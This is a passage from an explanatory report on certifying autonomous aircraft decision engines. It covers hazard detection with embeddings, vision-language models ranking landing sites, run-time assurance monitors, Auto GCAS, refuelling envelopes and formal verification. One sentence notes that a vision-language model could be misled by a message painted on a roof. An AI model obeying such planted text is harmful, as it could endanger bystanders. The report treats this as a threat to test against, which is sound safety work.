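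For example, with 200 safe scenes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 11th smallest distance. If a new safe scene comes from the same source as the other 200, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that its distance falls below the threshold and causes a false alarm is therefore at most 11/201, or about 5.5%, however crude the embedding model is.

The guarantee fails if the new scenes come from somewhere else. If all 200 safe scenes were in Virginia, the false alarm rate in the desert could be much higher than 5.5%. The 5.5% figure also covers only one kind of failure. A system that checks for ten kinds could raise false alarms in up to 55% of safe scenes, although the rate is usually lower because the alarms overlap.

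More importantly for an official, the guarantee does not cover missed hazards, because engineers set the threshold using only safe scenes. To set a similar limit on misses, they would need a representative sample of the hazards the aircraft will meet, which nobody can collect for unforeseen hazards. A good decoy may also pass the check easily, because it is designed to look familiar and safe.

### How much caution costs

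Ganai and colleagues tested the method on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The safe scenes contained objects such as ladders, paint cans and boxes, and the unsafe ones included a person on a ladder, caution tape and cables. They also tried giving the descriptions directly to general-purpose language models.

| Method | Unsafe scenes detected | Safe scenes passed |
|---|---|---|
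| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 89% | 40% |

Performance depended heavily on the choice of embedding model, and a model's results in one setting predicted its results in another poorly. Voyage AI's model scored 97% on both measures in a synthetic test about autonomous boats, but it missed two in five unsafe scenes on the robot. An official should therefore ask for results from the environment where the aircraft will operate.

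Suppose the robot results held for a helicopter, and 10 in every 1,000 planned landings involved a hazard that the engine would otherwise overlook. FORTRESS with Qwen2 would miss an average of 1.8 of these hazards and abandon 20 safe landings. The more cautious o4-mini would miss none but abandon 297 safe landings, or about 154 more for each extra hazard it caught. If only one landing in 1,000 involved such a hazard, that figure would rise to about 1,550.

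Abandoning a landing has its own risks. Even if every missed hazard caused a crash, o4-mini would do more harm than good in the first case if more than one in 154 abandoned landings ended in a crash. In the second case, the threshold would be one in 1,550. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how common the hazards are and how dangerous it is to abandon a landing. Testers can estimate that danger, but they can only guess how often an unforeseen hazard will occur.

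### When is returning to base unsafe?

An aircraft that detects trouble needs something safe to do next. Returning to base may be more dangerous than landing nearby if the aircraft is damaged or short of fuel. If someone is spoofing its satellite navigation, it may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. An enemy who learns that the aircraft returns to base when jammed can jam it to stop its deliveries, or follow it to find the base.

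Ortiz and colleagues note that many recovery methods steer towards a target chosen beforehand and assume that it stays safe. The Fire Scout's landing point after a lost link is one such target.

During normal flight, FORTRESS searches the camera image for alternative places that fit a general description, such as "empty flat roofs". It uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. On a small drone, the search took about six seconds. When an alarm came, the hazard check took about a hundredth of a second, and planning a path around the hazards took another 1.3 seconds. If the planner can't find a safe path to one place, it tries another.

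The drone flights show that the last two steps are quick enough for an emergency. They are weaker evidence that the method would work in the field, because motion-capture equipment supplied the drone's position. Ganai and colleagues compared the method's success with that of other planners only in simulation. FORTRESS also treats each hazard as a fixed circle, so it does not allow for someone walking towards the chosen roof.

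Sometimes the aircraft should continue its flight. AIAA lists fail-functional design, which keeps a system working after a failure, alongside fail-safe design. For example, a helicopter with a second way of finding its position could continue through jamming if turning back would take it over a town.

A military service may also rank the outcomes differently from a civil operator. AIAA notes that losing an autonomous vehicle may be acceptable on some missions, and that a service may prefer destroying a vehicle to letting an enemy capture its technology. Landing at once in an empty field may be the safest choice for bystanders but the worst for secrecy. A pilot could weigh these aims during the flight, but if there is no pilot, somebody has to rank them beforehand.

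### Searching for hazards before the flight

Engineers can find some of these problems by using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to examine how each command could do harm. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader.

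The analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram everyone and everything that gives commands, and the feedback each receives. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. The following examples use a landing helicopter's command to descend.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong context | The helicopter descends towards a person |
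| Not given when needed | It circles until it is short of fuel |
| Given too early or too late | It descends before the software has finished its map |
| Applied for too long or too short a time | It stops descending while it is still inside a dust cloud |

Next, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent it. In the table's second row, for example, they would ask why the helicopter might never find an acceptable site. Requiring it to keep enough fuel to reach a known alternative would protect it whether the delay was caused by shrubs, sandbags or something nobody had thought of.

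This is why STPA suits open environments better than a list of known faults. It can still miss hazards, because analysts may leave a connection out of the diagram or fail to see that a command is dangerous in some context. It also does not estimate how often a hazard will occur.

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems (SACE) also derives safety requirements by analysing the system in its environment. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes it as an eight-stage, iterative method for building a safety case in "complex but known" domains. The method therefore helps only if someone already knows the domain fairly well.

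Language models may suggest hazards that analysts have missed. Ganai and colleagues asked three language models to list up to 50 kinds of failure a drone might meet. Longer lists generally improved the detection of unsafe descriptions until the gains levelled off. With two of the embedding models, the generated lists worked better than one written by people. The unsafe descriptions were synthetic, so this does not show that the language models would anticipate failures in real flights. Such a list carries little risk as a supplement to the analysts' own work, because people can discard bad suggestions.

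### What certifiers mean by judgment

Costello and colleagues call judgment an intangible that is difficult to quantify or program. They contrast an objective task, such as staying 1,000 feet from other aircraft, with one that requires the pilot to interpret the surroundings and make the best decision. Engineers can prove that software follows the separation rule, but they would have to define "best" before they could prove that software makes the best decision.

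In the TALOS flights, judgment meant seeing that a rule did not fit, as with the tumbleweeds, and choosing the best of several acceptable sites. Pilots must also know when to break a rule. American civil regulations let the pilot in command deviate from any of the relevant flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues ask in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* whether software could have that authority, and whether a human who can't intervene in time is still the final authority.

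A decision engine that may break any rule could take the aircraft outside the limits that justified its clearance, but one that may never break a rule might hold its assigned altitude while the aircraft is on fire. Designers can avoid both problems by ranking the rules, so that the engine may cross an airspace boundary to avoid a collision but may not land on people to save the aircraft. The ranking records part of a pilot's judgment, but it covers only the conflicts that somebody thought of.

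Requirements about outcomes cover more situations than rules about particular objects. "Always keep two landing places within reach" protects the aircraft from many kinds of trouble without naming them. But the engine must still decide what counts as a landing place, so some of the difficulty remains. Sarathy and colleagues cite a 2019 report by an aviation software forum that found developers struggle to break contingency handling down into specific, testable functions.

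An official could also judge the engine by its decisions, without first defining judgment. An article in Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) discusses evaluation against human performance in uncertain environments and unforeseen situations, and calls for a clearly defined process. Testers could write scenarios and keep them secret from the developers. Pilots and the engine would face the same scenarios, and experienced commanders would rate the decisions without knowing who or what had made them. Because the developers would not have foreseen the conditions, the results would show how the engine copes with conditions that are new to it, though only those the testers had thought of.

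### Can a general-purpose model supply the judgment?

Software that measures only shape may rate an empty road and an empty roof as equally good places to land, but a person knows that traffic will return to the road. Ortiz and colleagues argue that large vision-language models have enough common sense to make this distinction, and that hand-written recovery rules can never cover every situation a drone will meet. Sarathy and colleagues are also hopeful that AI could make decisions in new conditions, but they warn that certification depends on test results, which are harder to repeat with software that learns.

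Ortiz and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated drone in a detailed model of a city. Conventional software finds flat surfaces and passes up to five images to a vision-language model, which ranks them. The drone flies to the top-ranked surface, and the model checks it again before the descent. Ordinary control software does all the flying. They did not let the model control the whole landing because it might describe things that aren't there, give inconsistent answers or take too long.

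Their main tests used two places, each with a clear roof and a cluttered one, and 20 runs for each set of conditions. In clear weather, every landing by the drone using GPT-5 met their safety criteria. They then added fog and rain.

| Model | Average response time | Safe landings in fog and rain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.8 seconds | 95–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 seconds | 90–100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.2 seconds | 30–90% |

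These are good results for models that nobody had trained to land drones, and they support the optimists' view. Other results might still make an official hesitate. InternVL 2.5, a model small enough to run on local equipment, chose the right roof every time when its images included a margin of 20% or 30% around each surface, but was wrong every time when the margin was 40%. GPT-5-nano often rejected good roofs because the tiles looked uneven.

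Newer models may not make these mistakes, but they could have other weaknesses that are hard to predict. Few engineers would have predicted that a slightly wider image could turn a perfect score into zero. A new model therefore needs its own tests, even if it is better on average.

The best scores also come from small samples. Twenty safe landings out of 20 give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%, and GPT-5 failed twice in its 80 runs in bad weather. Its 26-second response time is also a problem. A person can walk more than 30 metres in that time, so a landing site that was empty in the image may be occupied by the time the model approves it.

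Ortiz and colleagues assume that the camera, lidar and controls are trustworthy, so their results do not apply when an enemy interferes with those components. A model that can read text may also be misled by a message painted on a roof. Ortiz and colleagues plan to test the system with misleading text and symbols.

The evidence an official needs depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it can approve a site that the other checks would reject, its mistakes can kill people, and it needs a test record as strong as the engine's own. If it can only reject sites that have passed every other check, its mistakes mostly lead to missed deliveries, and an official could accept it on much weaker evidence, provided the helicopter still has somewhere safe to go when the model rejects every site.

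## Can the decision engine be confined within limits that an official can check?

An official needs less evidence about a vision-language model when the model is allowed to do less, and the same could be true of a whole decision engine. If simple, well-tested equipment can stop the engine before it crosses a safety limit, an official doesn't have to predict every choice the engine will make.

Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, propose that officials ask what an autonomous aircraft will not do. NAVAIR normally finds out what a system will do by testing it in all the conditions it may meet, but this would take too much time and money for an autonomous aircraft. Instead, the official approves a clearance envelope, the set of conditions and positions within which the aircraft may act autonomously. When the aircraft reaches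 an edge of the envelope, a controller takes over from the decision engine and flies a predictable manoeuvre to a safe place. For example, the official can check that a helicopter won't land on a slope steeper than the limit without knowing which corner of a field it will choose.

### The parts of a run-time assurance system

In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor watches a complex function in flight and replaces its output with a safe action when the aircraft is about to cross a limit. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to the "simplex architecture" of 1998, in which a simple, reliable controller protects a more capable but less certain one.

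ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, issued the first edition of standard F3269 in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), divides the system into five parts.

| Part | What it does | Example on a landing helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and recovery function use it | Rejects a height reading that jumps 100 feet in an instant |
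| Complex function | Does the main task, without full assurance to aviation standards | The decision engine chooses a landing site |
| Safety monitor | Compares the aircraft's behaviour, the function's output or both with the limits | Compares the wind with the wind limit |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Disconnects the decision engine |
| Recovery function | Provides known, safe commands | Flies the escape route |

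Engineers must develop every part except the decision engine to the level of assurance required for the hazard. If a wrong choice by the engine could kill someone, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function need the same assurance that the engine would have needed without them. This is practical because these parts are much simpler than the engine.

ASTM also intends the 2021 edition to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would help with the problem seen in TALOS, where each software repair weakened the evidence from earlier landings. With run-time assurance, tests of the monitor would still count after a change to the engine, provided the monitor works whatever the engine commands. The program would, however, have to remeasure how often the monitor needs to intervene.

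The standard warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A Navy program that uses a monitor would still have to do the analyses of the engine that the Pentagon's safety standard requires for a catastrophic hazard.

### When must the monitor act?

ASTM uses two boundaries. The outer one marks the limits of safe operation, and the system has failed if the aircraft crosses it. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor hands control to the recovery function. The gap between them has to be wide enough for the recovery to work.

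Let *S* be the set of safe states, where a state includes the aircraft's position, speed and direction. Let *R* be the set of states from which the recovery action would keep the aircraft in *S* from then on. A helicopter 10 metres above the trees is in *S*, but it is outside *R* if it is descending too fast to stop in time.

Detecting the problem and switching control both take time. Let *τ* be the longest possible delay between a check by the monitor and the moment when the recovery action takes effect. The monitor may leave the engine in control at time *t* only if

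*x*(*t* + *s*) ∈ *R* for every *s* from 0 to *τ*,

where *x* is the aircraft's state. This must hold whatever the engine commands during the delay, and for any wind within the assumed limits. The aircraft will then still be in *R* when the recovery action starts, so it will stay in *S*. An official can have this condition checked without knowing how the engine makes its decisions.

For example, an aircraft approaches a boundary at *v* = 1.5 metres per second. The monitor and switch take *τ* = 0.5 seconds, and the aircraft can then brake at *a* = 1 metre per second squared. The distance it needs is

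*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 0.75 + 1.125 ≈ 1.9 metres.

The monitor must therefore act at least 1.9 metres before the boundary, assuming that the engine holds a steady speed during the delay. If a faulty engine could accelerate the aircraft at 1 metre per second squared in that half second, the aircraft could reach 2 metres per second and need 2.9 metres to stop. At a steady 3 metres per second it would need 6 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

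A designer can also restrict the engine's commands gradually with a control barrier function. This is a function *h* of the aircraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The system accepts a command only if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*,

where the designer chooses the positive constant *α*. If *h* is the distance to the boundary and *α* is 0.5 per second, the aircraft may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 3 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. The system changes the engine's commands only when they would break this rule. A real aircraft can't change speed instantly, so *h* must also take its stopping distance into account, and the designer has to show that an acceptable command always exists.

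### Where the protection applies

A monitor is useful only where it can detect the danger and the aircraft has a way to escape. ASTM expresses this with sets:

coverage = (states that some recovery function can handle) ∩ (states in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour).

The designer must make sure that the aircraft uses the system only within this coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that any gap in coverage requires a new monitor or recovery function, or a ban on operating in that gap. TALOS stopped updating its wind estimate near the ground, so a monitor that relied on that estimate would have had such a gap there, even if the helicopter could still have climbed away.

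After the recovery function takes over, the aircraft may return inside the trigger threshold and the engine may resume control. If the aircraft can't return, the recovery function can keep flying it within the outer limits. Designers have to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the engine and the recovery function.

### Turning the SWEEP checks into an envelope

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu apply a clearance envelope to helicopter landings on unprepared ground. They turn the SWEEP checks, which naval crews use to judge a landing site, into eight pass-or-fail tests for an H-60. Four naval commanders considered this written procedure adequate if its assumptions held.

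| Test | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees nose to tail and 2 degrees side to side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
| Power | A 10% margin throughout the approach and landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet above sea level |
| Approach | A valid route from the starting point to a hover above the site |
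| Escape | A valid route back to the starting point |

The engine first checks that the helicopter has more fuel than it needs to return to a safe landing field. It then chooses a site, runs the tests and plans the approach. It repeats the SWEEP checks all the way to touchdown. If the site fails, the helicopter flies the escape route back to the starting point and looks for another site, or returns to base when fuel runs low.

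Eight pass-or-fail tests have 256 possible combinations of results, and the helicopter may land only if all eight results are passes. Costello and Xu also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test the procedure on 11 imaginary sites. The procedure accepted the one ideal site and rejected the other ten, each of which had one fault. They state that this is not a formal verification of the software. The test shows that the procedure combines the results correctly, but not that a helicopter can measure a slope or recognise an obstruction.

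To explain how much freedom the engine would have, they describe an empty football field at sea level in calm wind. Many spots between the goalposts would pass, and the official would clear the engine to choose any of them. But the wind test requires a headwind of at least 2 knots, so software that applied the table literally would reject the whole field on a day with no wind.

Anyone who reads the limits can spot and correct this mistake, which would be much harder if it were hidden in a neural network. The obstruction test is less transparent, because a monitor can't enforce it until somebody defines which objects "would hinder a safe landing".

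### The refuelling scheme of June 2021

In June 2021, certification specialists met online for two days to work out how the Navy might certify an autonomous function. They came from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA, the FAA, three universities and four aircraft companies, including Boeing and Aurora. Government officials usually discuss certification with one company at a time, but Costello and Adams report that everyone could contribute openly because the example was hypothetical.

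The example was an uncrewed jet taking fuel from another aircraft. In the Navy's method, the tanker trails a hose that ends in a drogue, a basket with a coupler at its centre. The receiving aircraft must put the tip of its probe into the coupler and push the drogue forward about 10 feet before fuel flows. Uncrewed aircraft had demonstrated much of this in 2006 and 2015, but under interim clearances, with extra precautions and a human in or on the loop. Participants at the summit wanted a route to a permanent clearance without a human in or on the loop.

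The participants agreed on a scheme that separates the risk of hitting the tanker from the difficulty of finding the drogue:

1. Conventional software uses satellite positioning to bring the receiver to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. Throughout the refuelling, a monitor keeps the receiver out of a three-dimensional keep-out zone around the tanker.
2. A neural network then locates the drogue in camera images, and the flight software steers the probe towards it. The aircraft may act autonomously only inside a "corridor of autonomy", a defined volume behind the tanker.
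3. After contact, the receiver pushes the drogue forward and holds its position by satellite while it takes on fuel. It then backs out to the starting point.

A joint government working group on AI in airworthiness later endorsed the results. The summit's approach limits how much an official has to believe about the neural network. If the network mistakes part of the tanker for a drogue, the monitor should prevent a collision even if no one can explain the mistake.

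In their refuelling paper, Costello and Xu assume that an F/A-18 tanker's drogue normally trails 42 feet behind the refuelling pod and 5 feet below it. The corridor has a radius of 5 feet and extends 10 feet each way from what they call the optimum refuelling point. They use the corridor to limit where the vision system may look for a drogue, so that the system ignores objects such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.

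A second limit, the "cone of happiness", restricts the probe's movement. The cone starts at the edge of the 8-inch coupler and widens towards the receiver, because a pilot can tolerate a larger misalignment at 10 feet than at 5 inches. If the probe tip leaves the cone, the aircraft slows down and returns to its starting point behind the drogue. Flight tests would be needed to set the cone's dimensions.

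The corridor's length also needs more work. One end has no margin whether the corridor is centred where the drogue normally trails, which puts its front end exactly where fuel starts to flow, or where fuel starts to flow, which puts its back end exactly where the drogue trails. In the first case, if the corridor also limited the aircraft's movement, as the summit intended, a receiver closing at 1.5 metres per second would trigger the monitor 1.9 metres before the front end and never get any fuel. Slowing to 0.3 metres per second would cut this distance to about 0.2 metres, but the corridor would still be too short.

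The summit called for some room around the normal positions, so the remedy is to lengthen the corridor. Costello and Xu report no flight data, and they acknowledge that officials would still have to examine emergencies, hardware failures, sensor limitations and cyber attacks. NAVAIR's technical experts would also have to agree on standards for the monitors.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

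Fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the Air Force's F-16s in 2014. It protects against crashes in which an undamaged aircraft is flown into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, links such crashes to 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map to predict whether it will hit the ground. If so, the software rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it but doesn't have to start it, so it works even if the pilot is unconscious. In ASTM's worked example, the complex function is the pilot. A pilot's licence is evidence of competence, but it does not rule out disorientation or loss of consciousness.

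The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s, including one flown by a disoriented pilot over Alaska in June 2020. These pages give little detail about their counting methods, but even the lowest figure is strong evidence that officials can trust software to take control of an aircraft for a narrow purpose.

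The U.S. Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NAVAIR officials will then gain experience with software that overrides a pilot.

The system must avoid false alarms as well as crashes. Air Combat Command says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. An earlier trigger would leave more room for the pull-up but would interrupt more safe flights, especially when pilots fly low on purpose.

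False activations matter because necessary ones are rare. Lockheed Martin reports an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the F-35 fleet, which will have more than 3,200 aircraft. That is about one for every 120 aircraft. If each aircraft had one false activation in its life, pilots would see about 120 false activations for every necessary one. The pilot who expected a single error to make others switch the system off was worried about such false activations. The number of lives saved doesn't measure how often they happen.

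An autonomous aircraft has no pilot who might get frustrated by false alarms and switch the monitor off, but the false alarms would still make missions fail. An official therefore needs figures for successful takeovers, unnecessary takeovers and missed dangers.

### How far does the precedent reach?

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for a landing helicopter. The terrain doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Even so, the Air Force Research Laboratory claims only that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 accidents. A landing helicopter has to approach the ground, so its monitor must distinguish a good descent from a bad one and detect people and vehicles that no stored map can show.

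The pilot's role after the pull-up is another difference. Popular Science describes two cases in which pilots fainted under high g-forces and the system took over, at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. A decision engine that mistook a pond for a field would probably make the same mistake again after a recovery, so designers need a rule to break this cycle, such as sending the aircraft home after a second takeover at the same site.

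### When the monitor shares the engine's mistake

Suppose an engine heads for a dangerous landing once in every 100 landings, and the monitor and recovery function fail to prevent it in one of every 1,000 such cases. If the failures are independent, a dangerous landing will occur once in 100,000 landings. Supporting that rate by testing the complete aircraft would take about 300,000 landings without a failure. Supporting only the failure rate of the monitor and recovery function would take about 3,000 successful takeovers, which the team could produce quickly by deliberately feeding the aircraft bad commands.

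But suppose that one in 100 of the engine's dangerous approaches comes from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor. Dangerous landings will then occur at least once in 10,000, ten times the calculated rate. The 3,000 takeovers would not have revealed this, because the sensors were working when the team sent the bad commands.

For example, a monitor that relied on TALOS's incomplete height map would have approved its route through the trees.

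The refuelling scheme has a similar weakness. The cone of happiness starts at the coupler, but the aircraft gets the coupler's position from the neural network. If the network places the coupler a foot too far to the left, the cone also moves a foot to the left. The probe can then stay inside the cone and still miss, because it has to arrive within 4 inches of the coupler's centre. The corridor, with a radius of 5 feet, would be too wide to reveal the error. The keep-out zone would still protect the tanker, because it relies on satellite positions, not the camera.

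One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A simple radar that measured the distance to the nearest object ahead could have stopped the helicopter before it reached the trees, without having to identify them. The input manager can also compare sources and reject data that don't agree. These measures reduce shared failures but can't eliminate them, because dust or jamming may affect several sensors at once, and a false reading can look plausible. An official should ask for tests in which the team corrupts the sensor data as well as the engine's commands.

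### States with no safe recovery

In some emergencies, no action is safe. A helicopter that loses engine power 30 feet above a crowded square may not be able to climb away or reach clear ground. The set *R* is then empty, so the monitor can't help, however early it detects the failure.

Designers can keep the aircraft out of many such states. They could forbid approaches over crowds, or require enough power to climb away after one engine fails. These limits reduce the places where the aircraft can work, and they don't cover unforeseen failures. The official must still accept the remaining risk, although a pilot in the aircraft's position might have no better option.

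Some recoveries are also safe only for a while. A jet that returns to a position behind the drogue is in no danger from the tanker, but it is still short of fuel. If it has enough fuel for five attempts and each has a 30% chance of failure, it will fail all five about once in 400 refuellings (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). The true risk could be much higher, because the turbulence or camera fault that spoiled the first attempt may spoil the others. The aircraft should therefore begin refuelling while it can still reach an airfield, which may rule out the long ocean crossings for which refuelling is most useful.

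More recovery functions would give the aircraft more options. ASTM allows several, and suggests that the monitor could choose the one with the least risk. But a monitor that has to compare a field, a river and a road in an emergency starts to need the judgment that made the engine hard to certify. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on how to choose when monitors and recovery functions conflict. An official has good reason to prefer a short list of recovery functions in a fixed order, even if a more elaborate system would sometimes find a better option.

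### When safe limits defeat the mission

An aircraft could satisfy most safety limits by never taking off, and each new limit adds a condition that can make it turn back. If each of the eight landing tests wrongly rejected 2% of good sites, and the errors were independent, the helicopter would reject about 15% of good sites (1 − 0.98⁸).

Designers can reduce this drawback by separating safety limits from preferences. A separate monitor could enforce a hard slope limit closer to what the helicopter can tolerate than TALOS's limit was, while the engine still ranked flatter sites higher. The engine could then choose a steeper site when Marines urgently needed water.

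In both papers, Costello and Xu expect the first clearance to restrict the aircraft to a narrow envelope. They hope that experience will produce standards that allow officials to enlarge it, eventually to match a qualified pilot's. A service may accept an aircraft of limited use for a time if it can learn from the flights. But the envelope will not necessarily grow. If an early limit compensates for judgment the engine lacks, safe flights within that limit provide little evidence about what would happen beyond it.

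### A permitted choice may still be unwise

The monitor allows any choice within the envelope. A monitor that enforced TALOS's contract would have let it land at the two Quantico sites that the safety pilot rejected, one near a road and the other near people.

Supporters can reply that operational testers, not certification officials, are responsible for judging how well the aircraft chooses. This division is fair when a poor choice only wastes time or fuel. If TALOS lands at the far end of a safe field, the Marines have to walk farther, but the certification official need not object.

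The reply does not work for the site near people, because choosing that site affects safety. The program can add a minimum distance from people and roads if the aircraft can detect them, and may have to add more limits as testers find other bad choices. The monitor will then enforce those limits, but it can't enforce one that nobody thought to add. If a choice within the limits could still kill someone, the official needs evidence about how the engine chooses as well as evidence that the monitor works.

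## What can proof, development evidence and a structured argument add?

A monitor can't show that an engine chooses well inside its limits, and no practical number of flights can show that its dangerous choices are rare enough. Civil aviation faced the second problem long ago with ordinary software. Nobody could run an airliner's control software for a billion hours before approving it, so regulators decided to examine how the developers had built and checked it.

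### How conventional software wins approval

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the main guidance for this work. Military airworthiness authorities sometimes use other software standards, but Sarathy and colleagues note that many of their objectives and activities are the same as DO-178C's.

Developers write requirements for the software, break them into more detailed ones and write code to satisfy each. They must be able to trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that traces to no requirement is a warning sign, because it could make the aircraft do something nobody asked for.

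Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If a failure would be major, the tests must run every statement. If it would be hazardous, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. If it would be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Under this last rule, the eight landing tests for the H-60 require only nine of the 256 possible combinations of results: one where every test passes, and eight where a single test fails. If a programmer had left out the wind check, the site with only a wind fault would wrongly pass, which would expose the mistake. Costello and Xu's imaginary sites follow the same pattern.

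DO-178C gives confidence because a person wrote each line of code for a stated reason and another person checked the line against that reason. The standard does not convert this evidence into a failure rate.

### Why these checks fail for a learned component

A neural network that finds people in camera images may contain millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no requirement corresponds to any single weight. AIAA accepts that two-way tracing between the requirements and the inside of an AI model may be impossible.

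Code coverage is poor evidence that a neural network works. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares, so a handful of images can exercise all of it. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless but hardly change the coverage.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must assess training data and validation methods as well as software. Standards bodies reached a similar view early on. SAE International's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, describes how and why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI.

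A system that keeps learning in flight may answer the same question differently on different days, which would undermine any test record. Developers can avoid this problem by freezing the network's weights before certification, so that the same image always produces the same answer. Even then, the network's code gives an engineer no reason to expect a right answer on the next image.

However, not every part of a decision engine has to be learned. TALOS followed written rules, and a designer can use a neural network only for perception and leave the choice of action to ordinary code. Engineers can check the parts that are not learned in other ways besides testing.

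### Checking every case in a small model

Model checking is a form of formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a design has a property. The engineer describes the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A program then searches every state the system can reach. If a state breaks the property, the program prints the sequence of events that led there.

One example is the rule "never descend when the site is blocked". In a small model, the site is either clear or blocked, and it can change at any step. The decision engine's belief about the site is one step old, because sensing takes time. The engine descends if it believes the site is clear and climbs otherwise. Starting from a clear site, the helicopter can reach four states.

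| Site | Engine's belief | Action | Is the rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Descend | Yes |
| Blocked | Clear | Descend | No |
| Clear | Blocked | Climb | Yes |
| Blocked | Blocked | Climb | Yes |

The checker would report the second row and the events that led to it: the site was clear, the helicopter began to descend, and a truck drove in. No change to the engine's logic can remove that state, because an engine can't react to a truck before detecting it.

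Engineers can prove two weaker rules instead. The helicopter never descends when it *believes* the site is blocked, and it never descends for more than one step after the site becomes blocked. The second rule is useful to an official because testers can measure how long a step lasts. If a step lasts three seconds and the helicopter descends at 2 metres per second, it may descend 6 metres before it reacts, so it must detect every obstacle from more than 6 metres above it.

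A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible combinations, and one with 60 has about 10¹⁸. Engineers therefore have to leave detail out of models of real systems to keep the search possible, and the proof doesn't cover what they leave out.

### Proving that an engine chooses rightly, given its beliefs

Some researchers make this kind of proof easier by writing the decision engine as a rational agent, a program organised around explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) argues that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as well as what it did. In the paper's example, a car that breaks the speed limit may have the wrong limit in its memory, or it may have judged that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash.

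If an autonomous helicopter lands on someone, engineers need to know what it believed about the site. If it believed the site was empty, they must repair its perception. If it believed someone was there and landed anyway, its decision rules are wrong. A rational agent's program records its beliefs and its reasons for an action, so engineers can check which fault occurred.

In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, Cameron, Webster and colleagues at the University of Liverpool tried this approach on a pilot's duties. They planned a simulated drone flight from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, mostly along civil air corridors. An agent would replace the pilot and have to follow Britain's Rules of the Air. They judged the whole task too large for the project, so they began with the components that detect and avoid other aircraft.

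In a 2011 companion study, *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and others checked a simple model of a drone's controller against a small subset of those rules. They then wrote a more advanced controller as a rational agent and used a model checker built for agent programs. This kind of checker can examine the program itself, which removes the risk that an engineer's separate model of it is wrong. It supplies the agent with every combination of the beliefs that matter. The eight landing tests would produce 256 combinations at each reassessment and 65,536 over two in a row, all of which a computer can check.

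In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues defend the limited aim of such proofs. They argue that engineers can prove that an agent never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be wrong. Engineers can't prove that it will always do the right thing, because nobody can fully describe the world it acts in.

A commander accepts that a lieutenant may misread a landing zone, but won't qualify one who might see people there and land anyway. An oral board samples this part of a candidate's judgment with a few questions. A model checker can look for a similar fault in a decision engine across all the cases in a model, but only for the choices that someone has written into that model.

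### Reactions, rules and principles

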